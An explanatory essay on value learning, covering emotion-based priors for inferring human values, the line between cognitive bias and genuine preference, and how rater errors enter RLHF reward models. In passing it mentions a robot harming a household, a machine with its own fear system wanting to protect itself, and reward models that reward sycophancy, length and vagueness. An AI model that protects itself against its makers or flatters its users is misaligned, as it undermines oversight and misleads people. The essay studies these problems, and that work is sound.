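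Brain research may supply some of the missing detail. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that many basic rewards shrink as people get more of them. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, whereas food keeps some of its appeal, possibly because the body can store fat but not water. A learner with this prior wouldn't infer from a thirsty person's first glass of water that the person wants many more.

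Sarma and Hay also hope that shared emotions will make disagreements easier to settle. In their example, one friend wants Indian food for dinner and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, Thai food will satisfy both. They suggest that a very intelligent machine might find similar solutions to conflicts between cultures. Sometimes it might, but shared emotions can also cause conflict. Two neighbours may claim the same strip of land because both are territorial, and recognising that they share this emotion, one of the deeply rooted ones Sarma and Hay mention, doesn't settle who gets the land.

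Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offer another way of dividing values. It adds a middle layer of reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving. A learner could start with these motives instead of having to discover them. But the paper presents this as only one possible division and gives no test for choosing between the two.

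### Assuming a machine is like us, or building it to be

Sarma and Hay distinguish *anthropomorphic bias*, the default assumption that any AI system will behave somewhat like a human, from *anthropomorphic design*, deliberately building a particular system to share important features with the human mind. Giving machines animal emotions would be anthropomorphic design. Sarma and Hay associate the bias with films about machines that hate humanity. The robot that cooked the pet, by contrast, did harm without malice. Against the bias, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of orthogonality, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Because machines don't resemble people by default, a designer who wants the resemblance has to build it in, and Sarma and Hay think safe machines may require this.

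Sarma and Hay's proposal can mean that a machine expects people to have mammalian emotions, or that it has such emotions itself. They describe the emotions as a prior on the values the machine is trying to infer, which fits the first reading, but they also describe desirable behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition", which fits the second. Only the first is a human-derived prior in the ordinary sense. The second also conflicts with a principle they quote from Stuart Russell, that a machine should have no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. A machine with its own fear system would probably have that desire.

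### Values as concepts with feelings attached

The seven systems may explain where values come from, but they don't define what a value is. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, takes a definition from reinforcement learning, where an agent's value function estimates the future reward it can expect from each situation. Standing outside a bakery with money has a high value even before the agent eats anything. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. In this account, the brain records how good each concept is through affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and people come to value the concept for its own sake.

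He supports this with cases where feelings behave as a value function should. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but when they lack salt they start to want and like it, so their evaluation depends on what their bodies need. Feelings also spread backwards from an event to whatever leads to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner updates its value function in a similar way, by passing value back to earlier situations.

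A machine using this definition would learn what a person experiences as rewarding, map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. Sarma and Hay propose a short list of motives in advance, whereas Sotala has the machine discover each person's sources of reward, including moral intuitions that come from culture. His proposal therefore mainly assumes how values form and assumes less about which values people have. It can accommodate more variation between people but gives a learner less to start with.

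The definition also counts too much as a value. The fear that makes someone avoid zoos qualifies because it is a strong feeling attached to a concept, although many people with phobias would be glad to lose them. Liking and wanting involve different processes in the brain, and Sotala partly deals with this kind of problem by relying more on liking, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. He says this choice rests on intuition and needs further investigation. He also admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

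### The proposal from evolutionary psychology

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases value learning on evolution, the process that produced human emotions. It defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people, as social animals, prefer. Its author offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The author objects that nobody can tell whether CEV would produce a single answer.

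The post defines what a machine should aim for, but the definition could also serve as a prior. According to the post, evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning they rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. They rank human extinction below almost everything else, but they don't determine how a society should balance individual rights against group cohesion. Many different reward functions are therefore compatible with them.

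The author concedes that evolutionary psychology is far from mature and that much of it could be described as "plausible just-so-hypotheses". So for now, the prior would be strong mainly on questions such as whether to kill everyone, which a designer could answer just as well by guessing.

Several commenters attack the proposal:

- One argues that human values conflict too much to serve as a standard. The author replies that the definition covers only what the great majority share, and leaves open what to do if a few percent of people carry different genes. The commenter answers that on political questions the split is closer to 50–50.
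- The same commenter warns that evolved values favour one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a recent development. The author agrees about life on the savannah, but says that in a world with nuclear weapons, intelligent people have good reason to treat the whole species as their tribe. The commenter points out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.
- Another commenter thinks the proposal continues CEV more than it replaces it, since the post itself falls back on something like CEV when evolved preferences no longer suit modern life. In reply, the author of *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* admits that the title oversimplified, but maintains that reflecting on one's values is itself a human adaptation.

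The replies about tribes and CEV both rely on reflection to correct what evolution produced. Calling reflection an adaptation explains why people reflect, but not what they will conclude, which a learner would need to predict.

### Rage and fear are on the list too

A prior that includes everything mammals feel will include rage as well as care. A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point about human values in general, which include ambition and dominance, and concludes that copying them into a machine would not make it safe. In reply, the author agrees that human-like behaviour is a difficult place to start, and proposes that a machine keep the widely shared belief that humans have a right not to be killed, without claiming that right for itself.

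How much this matters depends on whether the machine is meant to expect rage from people or to have a rage system of its own. A machine that knows people get angry can avoid provoking them, but Sarma and Hay don't explain how to keep a machine with its own rage system harmless.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that designers screen human drives, keep the useful ones, and discard aggression and power-seeking. They also describe a plan by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which he estimates is roughly 96% of the brain, and a small "steering subsystem" that genes build and that trains the rest. He wants researchers to identify the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings, edit them, and install the edited versions in machines.

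Editing the drives would answer the objection if someone could do it, but a designer would need some other standard to decide which to keep. A designer who deletes rage and keeps care may delete too much, since anger also moves people to resist injustice. Removing one drive may also change the rest, because in Sarma and Hay's account seeking enables all the others and fear can turn into seeking or rage.

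### Whether emotions are innate

Not all psychologists believe that people are born with separate circuits for emotions such as fear and rage. Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known critic of this view. Her paper *The theory of constructed emotion* explains emotion through categorization and interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. On this account, the brain uses learned concepts to interpret sensations, so a racing heart could be fear on a cliff or excitement at a concert. *Grounding Insight* (2026) cites the paper in work on emotional signals for reinforcement learners.

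If Barrett is right, people may share pleasant and unpleasant feelings without sharing seven ready-made emotions. This would weaken Sotala's definition less, because it relies on those feelings and on how a person appraises an event. Sotala quotes psychologists who note that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees each as a loss.

*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) sides with Panksepp, citing research that increasingly finds similar brain mechanisms for emotion across species. Sarma and Hay acknowledge competing theories in the field but leave them to future work. Sarma and colleagues later named replicating key studies as the next step.

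Researchers can build a prior without settling this dispute, as long as people have similar motives. Nearly all parents dread losing a child, whether that dread is innate or constructed. The dispute does affect the value of evidence from animals. If people construct their emotions from learned concepts, studies of rats reveal less about human grief, and a prior based on those studies should be broader.

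Similar doubts exist about values themselves. In *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, a forum discussion, a supporter of shard theory rejects the idea that genes determine much of human value in complicated ways. Shard theory holds that people mostly learn their values from simple reward signals. The seven systems might still serve as such signals, but a machine would then need to know a person's history to predict which values the signals produced.

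### What evolution favoured and what people value

Natural selection favours traits that spread genes, which isn't what most people are trying to do. Sotala explains why people's goals can differ from what selection favours. An animal can't observe how its actions affect its reproductive success over a lifetime, so it evolved to find things rewarding that helped its ancestors reproduce, such as eating. These rewards remain when the environment changes. For example, people who use contraception still enjoy sex, even though that enjoyment evolved because sex led to reproduction.

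*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* raises the problem with the example of people who love sugar and fat and develop diabetes. A machine could respect the appetite they have, or the appetite they would have if they had evolved for modern life. According to the paper, evolutionary theory doesn't really settle which to respect. It proposes that the machine discuss with people what they would want on reflection.

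The post claims that giving moral weight to machines is maladaptive, because people evolved moral concern for creatures that also evolved. One commenter objects that any sentient being's suffering matters, whatever evolution favours. The author replies that the claim is practical advice for people who don't want humanity to go extinct, which nearly everyone agrees would be bad. This reply relies on what people want, so what evolution favoured no longer settles whether to give machines moral weight.

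Philosophers call deriving claims about value from facts alone the *naturalistic fallacy*. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* argues that evolutionary approaches to ethics can avoid this fallacy, because knowing how values arise may help in judging them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines the possibility that the origins of values also count against them.

The objection is much stronger against defining human values as evolved adaptations than against using those adaptations as a prior. Under that definition, people who reject one of their adaptations are wrong about their own values. Sarma and Hay need only the factual claim that evolved emotions are a good first guess at what people care about, and a learner can drop the guess when people show they want something else.

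### Has anyone built one?

No one appears to have built a value learner with such a prior. The papers from 2016 and 2018 propose a research programme but report no implementation, and in 2024 Mineault and colleagues still listed the study of ancient drives as an opportunity for future work. They note that researchers understand food rewards fairly well but know much less about affection, parental care and other social instincts, which matter most for a household robot. Reward functions also change with age and social setting, so one fixed set of weights would not fit even one person.

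Some artificial agents have something like emotions. Sotala describes a simple agent, built by Marinier and Laird, that learned faster than a standard reinforcement learner because its emotions gave it frequent feedback on its progress instead of a single reward at the goal. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent with several needs that it has to meet separately. Both agents use emotion to guide their own behaviour, and neither is designed to infer what a person wants.

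Sarma and Hay suggest testing their idea by applying inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the inferred goals. Similar goals would support a shared starting point. To build the prior, someone would still have to convert the seven systems into probabilities over reward functions. Statisticians can do this for travel choices using minutes and dollars, but grief and play have no agreed units.

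## What separates a bias from a value

Anyone who builds a prior from measurements of people's emotions or choices has to decide which measurements reflect what people value and which reflect mistakes. The word "bias" makes this sound easier than it is, because it has several meanings.

### Five ways to go wrong

Take a manager who scores job applications out of 100. She can go wrong in at least five ways.

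| Kind of error | Definition | What the manager does | Standard that makes it an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Scatter in no particular direction | Gives the same application 68 one day and 73 the next | Her own average score |
| False belief | A mistake about a fact | Rejects someone because she thinks a genuine diploma is fake | The facts |
| Inconsistency | Judgements or choices that no single ranking could produce | Prefers Ann to Bob, Bob to Cy, and Cy to Ann | Rules of consistency |
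| Cognitive bias | A systematic departure from a stated standard | Gives a higher score to whatever she reads first | A rule that reading order shouldn't count |
| Social prejudice | Treating people worse because of the group they belong to | Takes points off for foreign names | A moral rule of equal treatment |

More data reduces only random error. If a rater's scores are typically off by 10 points in either direction, the average of 100 independent scores will be off by about 1. But if she also takes 5 points off anyone with a foreign name, the average of 100 scores for such a person will still be about 5 points too low.

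The categories overlap. The manager may mark down foreign names because she wrongly believes that foreign degrees are worth less, and better information could then correct her. But if she simply dislikes foreigners, she has made no factual mistake and her choices may be consistent. A machine that corrected only errors of fact and logic would then keep the prejudice and might record it as one of her values. The prejudice counts as an error only if someone applies the moral rule.

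Calling a choice biased presupposes a standard, so every row needs an entry in the last column. This includes random error, because scores have to scatter around something. Two people can agree on every fact about a choice and still disagree about which standard applies.

### Cases with a clear standard

Sometimes nobody seriously disputes the standard. In the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% of the students picked the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

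P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

whatever Linda is like. Tastes don't come into it. If there were a prize for picking a true description, anyone who wanted the prize would do at least as well by picking "bank teller". Some psychologists reply that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. So an observer has to know which question people thought they were answering. After that, the rules of probability are enough to show who is wrong.

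*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives a more everyday example, in which some energy companies sell exactly the same product at different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because customers presumably want to pay less and the prices rank the tariffs objectively. Most choices a value learner has to interpret have no such ranking.

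### Cases without one

Infante and colleagues contrast the tariffs with a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the owners. The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

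If all that matters is what people take home, the owners' and choosers' figures should match, so the gap between them is a mistake. That standard doesn't determine whether the owners' figure is too high or the choosers' is too low. Someone could also reject the standard, because if parting with a mug really hurts, an owner has a good reason to ask for more. It would then be a factual question whether parting with it hurts as much as the owner expects. An owner who overestimates the pain has a false belief, but one who predicts it correctly seems to be expressing a value.

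People's reports of their own happiness can't settle such cases because they have the same weakness, as Infante and colleagues point out. How much weight people give to one part of their lives depends on whether they happen to be thinking about it.

A smoker may say he wants to quit but keep smoking. If he underestimates the risks, like the smoker de Font-Reaulx describes, he has a false belief. But many smokers know the risks. If a smoker has thrown away his cigarettes and paid for courses to help him quit, and has started again every time, his next cigarette is a failure of self-control by his own standard. Infante and colleagues are sceptical about hidden true preferences in general, but they allow that it may be reasonable to model such a drug user as two systems in conflict.

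The standard here comes from the smoker's own efforts to stop, so it doesn't apply to a woman who knows the risks, enjoys smoking and doesn't want to quit. A doctor can truthfully tell her that smoking is bad for her, but a choice can be bad for someone without being an error of reasoning. Infante and colleagues make the same point about a two-year-old who wants chocolate. The parent has good reason to limit it, but the child is right that chocolate is pleasant.

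*Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) reports a harder case from the AI researcher Owain Evans. Someone has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Evans asks whether this is a bias or a value of living for the moment. Going to the party is a lapse if the standard is her earlier plan, but if the standard is what she most wants that evening, the mistake would be to stay home and clean. If a housemate is relying on her promise, going also wrongs the housemate, though breaking a promise is not in itself a cognitive bias.

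*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) proposes using people's own plans as the standard, but concedes that preferences based on a person's values don't cover every choice. The proposal works better for a smoker whose plan to quit has survived many relapses than for someone who decides on Monday to clean on Friday, because the cleaning plan may rest only on a guess that Friday would be free.

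The same tendency can be an error in one setting and a value in another, as with favouring one's own family. If a manager hires her nephew over a better candidate, she breaks the rules of her job. If she spends her evenings helping him with his homework instead of helping a needier child down the street, few people would call her biased, although some moral philosophers hold that everyone's interests should count equally. She cares more about her nephew in both settings and isn't mistaken about any fact. If a machine treated this preference as an error everywhere, it would conclude that parents don't really care more about their own children. Treating it as a value everywhere would lead the machine to help managers hire relatives over better candidates.

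### Preference purification

Economists run into the same difficulty when they try to measure people's welfare from their choices. The traditional method assumes that people choose what is best for them, which can't be right if they choose one thing in the morning and the opposite in the afternoon. Many behavioural economists respond with *preference purification*, which means reconstructing what a person would choose without errors of reasoning and treating that as the true preference. It rests on three premises:

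1. Beneath their choices, people have stable preferences that don't change with irrelevant features of the situation.
2. When people's choices depart from these preferences, they have made an error of reasoning, because they lacked attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. A person's welfare is whatever the corrected preferences favour.

A value learner that models human error is attractive because it seems to correct people without overruling them. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that they want to make people better off as judged by those people themselves, and such a learner does something similar. The one that Evans and colleagues built inferred that an agent probably preferred the vegetarian café and attributed the agent's choice of donuts to temptation.

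One of the few worked-out methods comes from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using inconsistent survey answers the patient gave earlier. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, with parameters for how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more the patient weighs losses than gains. The doctor then resets those parameters to the values that expected utility theory requires, which gives the corrected preferences.

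Infante and colleagues test this method on the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles:

- **Situation 1:** $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Situation 2:** an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in Situation 1 and the bigger prize in Situation 2. Write u(x) for the utility of winning x, set u(0) = 0, and use m for $500,000 and M for $2,500,000. The choice in Situation 1 requires

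u(m) > 0.10 u(M) + 0.89 u(m), which simplifies to 0.11 u(m) > 0.10 u(M)

while the choice in Situation 2 requires

0.10 u(M) > 0.11 u(m).

No set of utilities is consistent with both choices. The theory allows either choice on its own, so it rules out the pair without showing which choice is wrong.

The doctor's method would treat such a patient as having misjudged the probabilities, because people give more weight to the step from 99% to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. Infante and colleagues object that people who choose this way act as if they held false beliefs but don't actually hold them. They read the probabilities in the question, and if someone asked them how likely a 1% outcome was, they would answer 1%.

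The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, gave the paradoxical answers himself. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets and asked himself whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he concluded that his choice in Situation 2 was the mistake. This was a reasonable way to decide, but someone else could think just as carefully and change the other answer.

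### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. No economist claims that people are literally built like this, but the method requires people to have something like the inner agent's capacity for coherent preferences, and Infante and colleagues find no support for that in psychology.

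Part of their complaint is that purifiers give psychological explanations for mistakes but treat rational choice as if it needed no explanation. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2 doesn't help much. System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect System 2 to have a full set of preferences.

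They also offer a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria, chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that these facts don't make either option better overall, and he may feel the same pull as Joe towards whichever is at the front. If he follows it, he breaks no principle of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, even though he has none of the limitations that are supposed to explain Joe's behaviour.

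The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of purification, replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks it is clear enough that health matters more to Joe than sweets, so Joe would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake. Hausman also suggests that experimenters could discover preferences by presenting the options without bias.

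In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that Joe's regret depends on context too. In front of the mirror, with no appetite, he regrets the cake. If he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He cares about health and about small pleasures, and how he balances them depends on what he is attending to. Asking him which situation brings out his true self wouldn't help, because his answer might vary too. Experiments that look unbiased can also give conflicting results. People sometimes choose one option over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected, even though asking for a choice and asking for a price both look like fair methods.

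This rejoinder is convincing when the evidence is an occasional regret, but weaker when someone regrets the same thing in every mood, including the mood in which he does it, as some addicts do. Infante and colleagues describe a Joe who merely likes cake, but Hausman's example works best when Joe resembles the smoker.

### Correcting preferences without an inner agent

Purification can also use a different definition, in which a person's corrected preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. These preferences don't have to exist already, hidden in her mind, just as the corrected version of a letter doesn't have to exist before someone corrects it.

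Joe, for instance, intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and knows that the choice is his, yet intends to take the cake. He could make these attitudes consistent with a single change, either by switching his intention from cake to fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. The obvious tiebreaker, and a sensible one, is that health is generally good for people. It fits Hausman's view that preferences are evidence about welfare and that satisfying them doesn't constitute welfare. But it relies on something other than Joe's own attitudes, so anyone who uses it can no longer claim to make him better off purely by his own judgement.

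Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also drops the inner agent and grants that people ought to have consistent preferences. She argues that purification still fails whenever their desires are too vague to settle the details. In one of her examples, someone is looking for a flat:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
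| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she always prefers the flat that is better on more counts, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. An estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could send her round this circle until her money ran out. She has a good reason to break the circle, but she could break it at any of the three comparisons, and her desires may not favour one over another. The fallacy in Thoma's title is to infer that she already has a precise ranking because she ought to settle on one. Until she does, there may be nothing more for better methods of studying her to discover.

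Thoma doesn't claim that every inconsistency is of this kind. Some people do misunderstand their options, and correcting them is straightforward. An article published by the LSE concludes that inconsistent choices alone don't show that someone has made a mistake, and that specific grounds, such as a false belief, are also needed.

### Four axioms that conflict

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* turns the dispute into what it calls an impossibility result. It uses four axioms, which in plain terms come to this:

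- **Normative individualism:** what is better for a person has to be based on that person's choices. If someone chooses fruit over cake in every context, fruit is better for them, and cake can be better only if they would choose it in at least one context.
- **Behavioural context-independence:** people make the same choice in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for a person is the same in every context.
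- **Consumer sovereignty:** whatever a person chooses in a context is better for them in that context.

If people's choices never vary with context, all four can hold at once, and an economist can infer a person's welfare directly from their choices, as traditional welfare economics does.

Joe violates behavioural context-independence because he chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front, and that fruit is better when fruit is at the front. Normative context-independence implies that the same option is better both times. An economist must therefore give up one of these two axioms. Purifiers give up consumer sovereignty, but then they have to say which option is better for Joe, and either answer is consistent with normative individualism because he sometimes chooses cake and sometimes fruit.

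Joe's case alone proves that the axioms conflict. The wider conclusion, that there might be no general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones, is less certain. An economist with other evidence, for instance that Joe never saw the fruit, can still settle a particular case. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) ask economists to state openly which values they rely on, and propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for people's errors.

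Another way out is to let true preferences depend on context. Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that they sometimes do but argues that economists can still use them to judge welfare. On this view, economists should find out why a particular choice varies, because the reason determines whether they may correct it. Correcting Joe respects his preferences if he takes the cake because a pillar hides the fruit, but there is nothing to correct if he likes both equally well and chooses based on the display. This position seems the most useful for anyone who has to act on the answer, although it requires a separate investigation of each kind of choice instead of one general method. The broader view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences also still has defenders, including Fumagalli (2025), whose *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories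 of Welfare* replies to the objection about inner agents.

### What a value learner may assume

A value learner may assume that people have aims and that some of their choices serve those aims badly. It can treat a choice as a mistake when the standard for judging that choice rests on evidence besides the choice itself, such as a list of prices, a fact the person got wrong, or a long record of trying to stop the behavior.

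It may not assume that everyone has a complete ranking of outcomes that enough data will reveal. A learner that uses the ordinary Boltzmann model does assume this, because it explains all of a person's choices by a single reward function. Suppose Joe picks the cake 90% of the time when it is at the front and 10% of the time when the fruit is. A learner that ignores the display and assumes β = 1 will reach one of these conclusions, depending on how the staff arrange the counter:

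| Days with cake at the front | Share of days Joe picks cake | Inferred advantage of cake |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 2.2 units |
| Three in four | 70% | 0.85 units |
| Half | 50% | 0 |

More data would make the learner more certain of its figure, but that figure depends on the staff as much as on Joe. A better model would include the display, but the model's designer would still have to decide whether to count the display's effect as part of Joe's values or as an error.

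The learner could keep a range of values instead of a single number. Someone who would give up only $3.12 for a mug but wouldn't sell it for less than $7.12 could have a recorded value of "between $3.12 and $7.12". But a machine that has to rank the mug against a $5 book needs one number. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that, under four axioms they consider natural, the number has to come from a Hurwicz criterion, which is a weighted average of the two ends of the range:

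value = α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest

With α = 0.5 the mug is worth $5.12, more than the book, and with α = 0.75 it is worth $4.12, less than the book. The two prices don't determine α. Burone and Decancq call choosing α an unavoidable normative choice, so whoever sets it is making a value judgement on the person's behalf.

Sometimes a machine will have to act anyway, like the doctor with the unconscious patient. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor tidying up the patient's answers to get a workable set of preferences, provided the doctor doesn't claim that the patient already had them. They compare this to an economic model that needs one home address for every jobseeker, even those with two homes or none. This difference matters when Joe is awake and objects to the fruit. If the designers regard a preference for fruit as his true preference, the machine will count his objection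 as another error, but if they regard it as a working assumption, the machine can take his objection as a reason to change it.

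## How human biases enter the learned objective

RLHF trains a chatbot on comparisons that other people made earlier, so their mistakes are in its reward function before any user can object. Mistakes can enter when a developer picks the raters, when the raters read the question and when they judge the answers. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons and optimising the chatbot against it can then turn a slight bias in the data into a strong habit, even if both steps work as designed.

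### Who does the rating

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) judge RLHF as if it were a survey and find that it falls short of the usual standards. The weak points they list include how developers define the population they want to describe, how they combine conflicting answers, and construct validity, or whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. Much of their evidence comes from OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it partly reflects what one company chose to disclose.

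Suppose half of a chatbot's users want blunt comments on their writing and half want gentle ones. A representative group of raters would choose the blunt comment half the time, and the reward model would give bluntness no reward. If 80% of the raters prefer bluntness, the group will choose the blunt comment 80% of the time, and with β = 1 bluntness will earn a reward of ln 4, about 1.4. Hiring ten times as many raters from the same source would not change the 80%. Giving more weight to the raters who prefer gentle comments could correct the skew, but that requires knowing who the raters are and what mix of users to aim for.

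Outsiders mostly can't check how raters' biases affect a model, because as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human raters. If those systems were trained on people's comparisons, the people who made them still influence the result, but less visibly. Pretraining also introduces sampling bias, because most of the text the model learns from is Western, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*.

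### How the question is put

D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. If the instructions call for thoroughness, raters may pick long answers they wouldn't have picked for themselves. A developer can have good reasons for an instruction, such as a rule against helping with weapons, but the rule is still the company's decision, and the reward model stores it in the same numbers as the raters' own preferences. D'Alonzo and colleagues therefore compare RLHF to content moderation as well as to a survey, and they consider RLHF's rules harder to scrutinise because they are buried so deep in the system.

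Some answers collected for RLHF don't express a preference. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF Is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion), constructed preferences (which people form while answering) and artifacts of how the question was asked. They suspect that RLHF may be treating noise as signal and artifacts as human values.

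The harm done by non-attitudes depends on how raters answer when they have no opinion. Suppose half the raters have a view about two answers, and 80% of those prefer the shorter one. If the other half choose at random, the shorter answer wins 65% of comparisons. The reward model still ranks it first, but its lead in reward is 0.6 instead of the 1.4 it would be if only raters with a view were counted. If the other half instead pick the longer answer because it looks like more work, the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model ranks it first.

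Researchers can also try to change how raters answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies on whether a designer can bring people's expressed preferences closer to the choice model that the algorithm assumes. This would make the data easier to interpret, but raters who have learned to answer to fit that model may reveal less about what they would otherwise have chosen.

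### How raters judge

Careful raters can still err together if they share a false belief. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who wants a quick and safe journey will prefer the cliff road if they think the car drives perfectly. But if the car is still slightly clumsy after training, it may go over the edge, and the longer road would have been the better choice. The rater's only mistake was overestimating the car's ability.

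Standard RLHF assumes that raters judge only the stretch of behaviour they saw. A refinement assumes that they compare each action with the best possible one, which presupposes that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace this presupposition with whatever the rater believes about the agent's abilities. In their human study, priming people with different beliefs about those abilities significantly changed their preferences. So if every rater has watched the same impressive demonstration, they will err in the same direction. On their analysis, raters should ideally have an accurate belief about what the agent can achieve after training. It would be accurate to expect perfect behaviour if feedback were perfect and unlimited and the agent could learn any behaviour, but real projects don't meet these conditions.

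Raters also neglect long-term consequences, according to Horter and colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) names changes in the rater's state as another source of bias and proposes an audit to detect them.

### Why more data doesn't help

Take another invented case, in which raters compare answers that are equally good but differ in length, and pick the longer one 75% of the time for its length alone. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the reward model needs a gap d between the two rewards such that

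1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.75, which gives d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1

Length therefore adds 1.1 units of reward. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.45 with 100 comparisons and about ±0.045 with 10,000. More comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't correct it, just as averaging a hundred scores didn't remove the manager's deduction for foreign names. The formula has no term for a mistake that most raters share, so the mistake enters the learned reward as something they value.

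A reward of 1.1 for length can offset a substantial difference in quality. If two answers were equally long and one was better by 1.1 units, raters would pick the better one three times out of four. Under the fitted reward, making the worse answer longer cancels that advantage. The 75% figure also doesn't show how the bias is distributed among raters. The reward model would learn the same 1.1 if half the raters always picked the longer answer and the other half chose at random.

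### What reward models actually favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in real systems. They tested five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. They then had the model rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting and should differ in little except the feature.

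Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three commercial chat models judged them directly. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. The models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time.

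The 89.5% result for lists is the easiest to defend, although it looks the worst. People in the study liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. Whether this preference is a bias depends on why people like lists. If lists make answers easier to use, the reward models learned a real preference. If people like lists because they look organised, raters and reward models share a mistake, and comparing them can't reveal it. The instructions may also have contributed to participants' preference for lists, since they asked participants to pay close attention to formatting.

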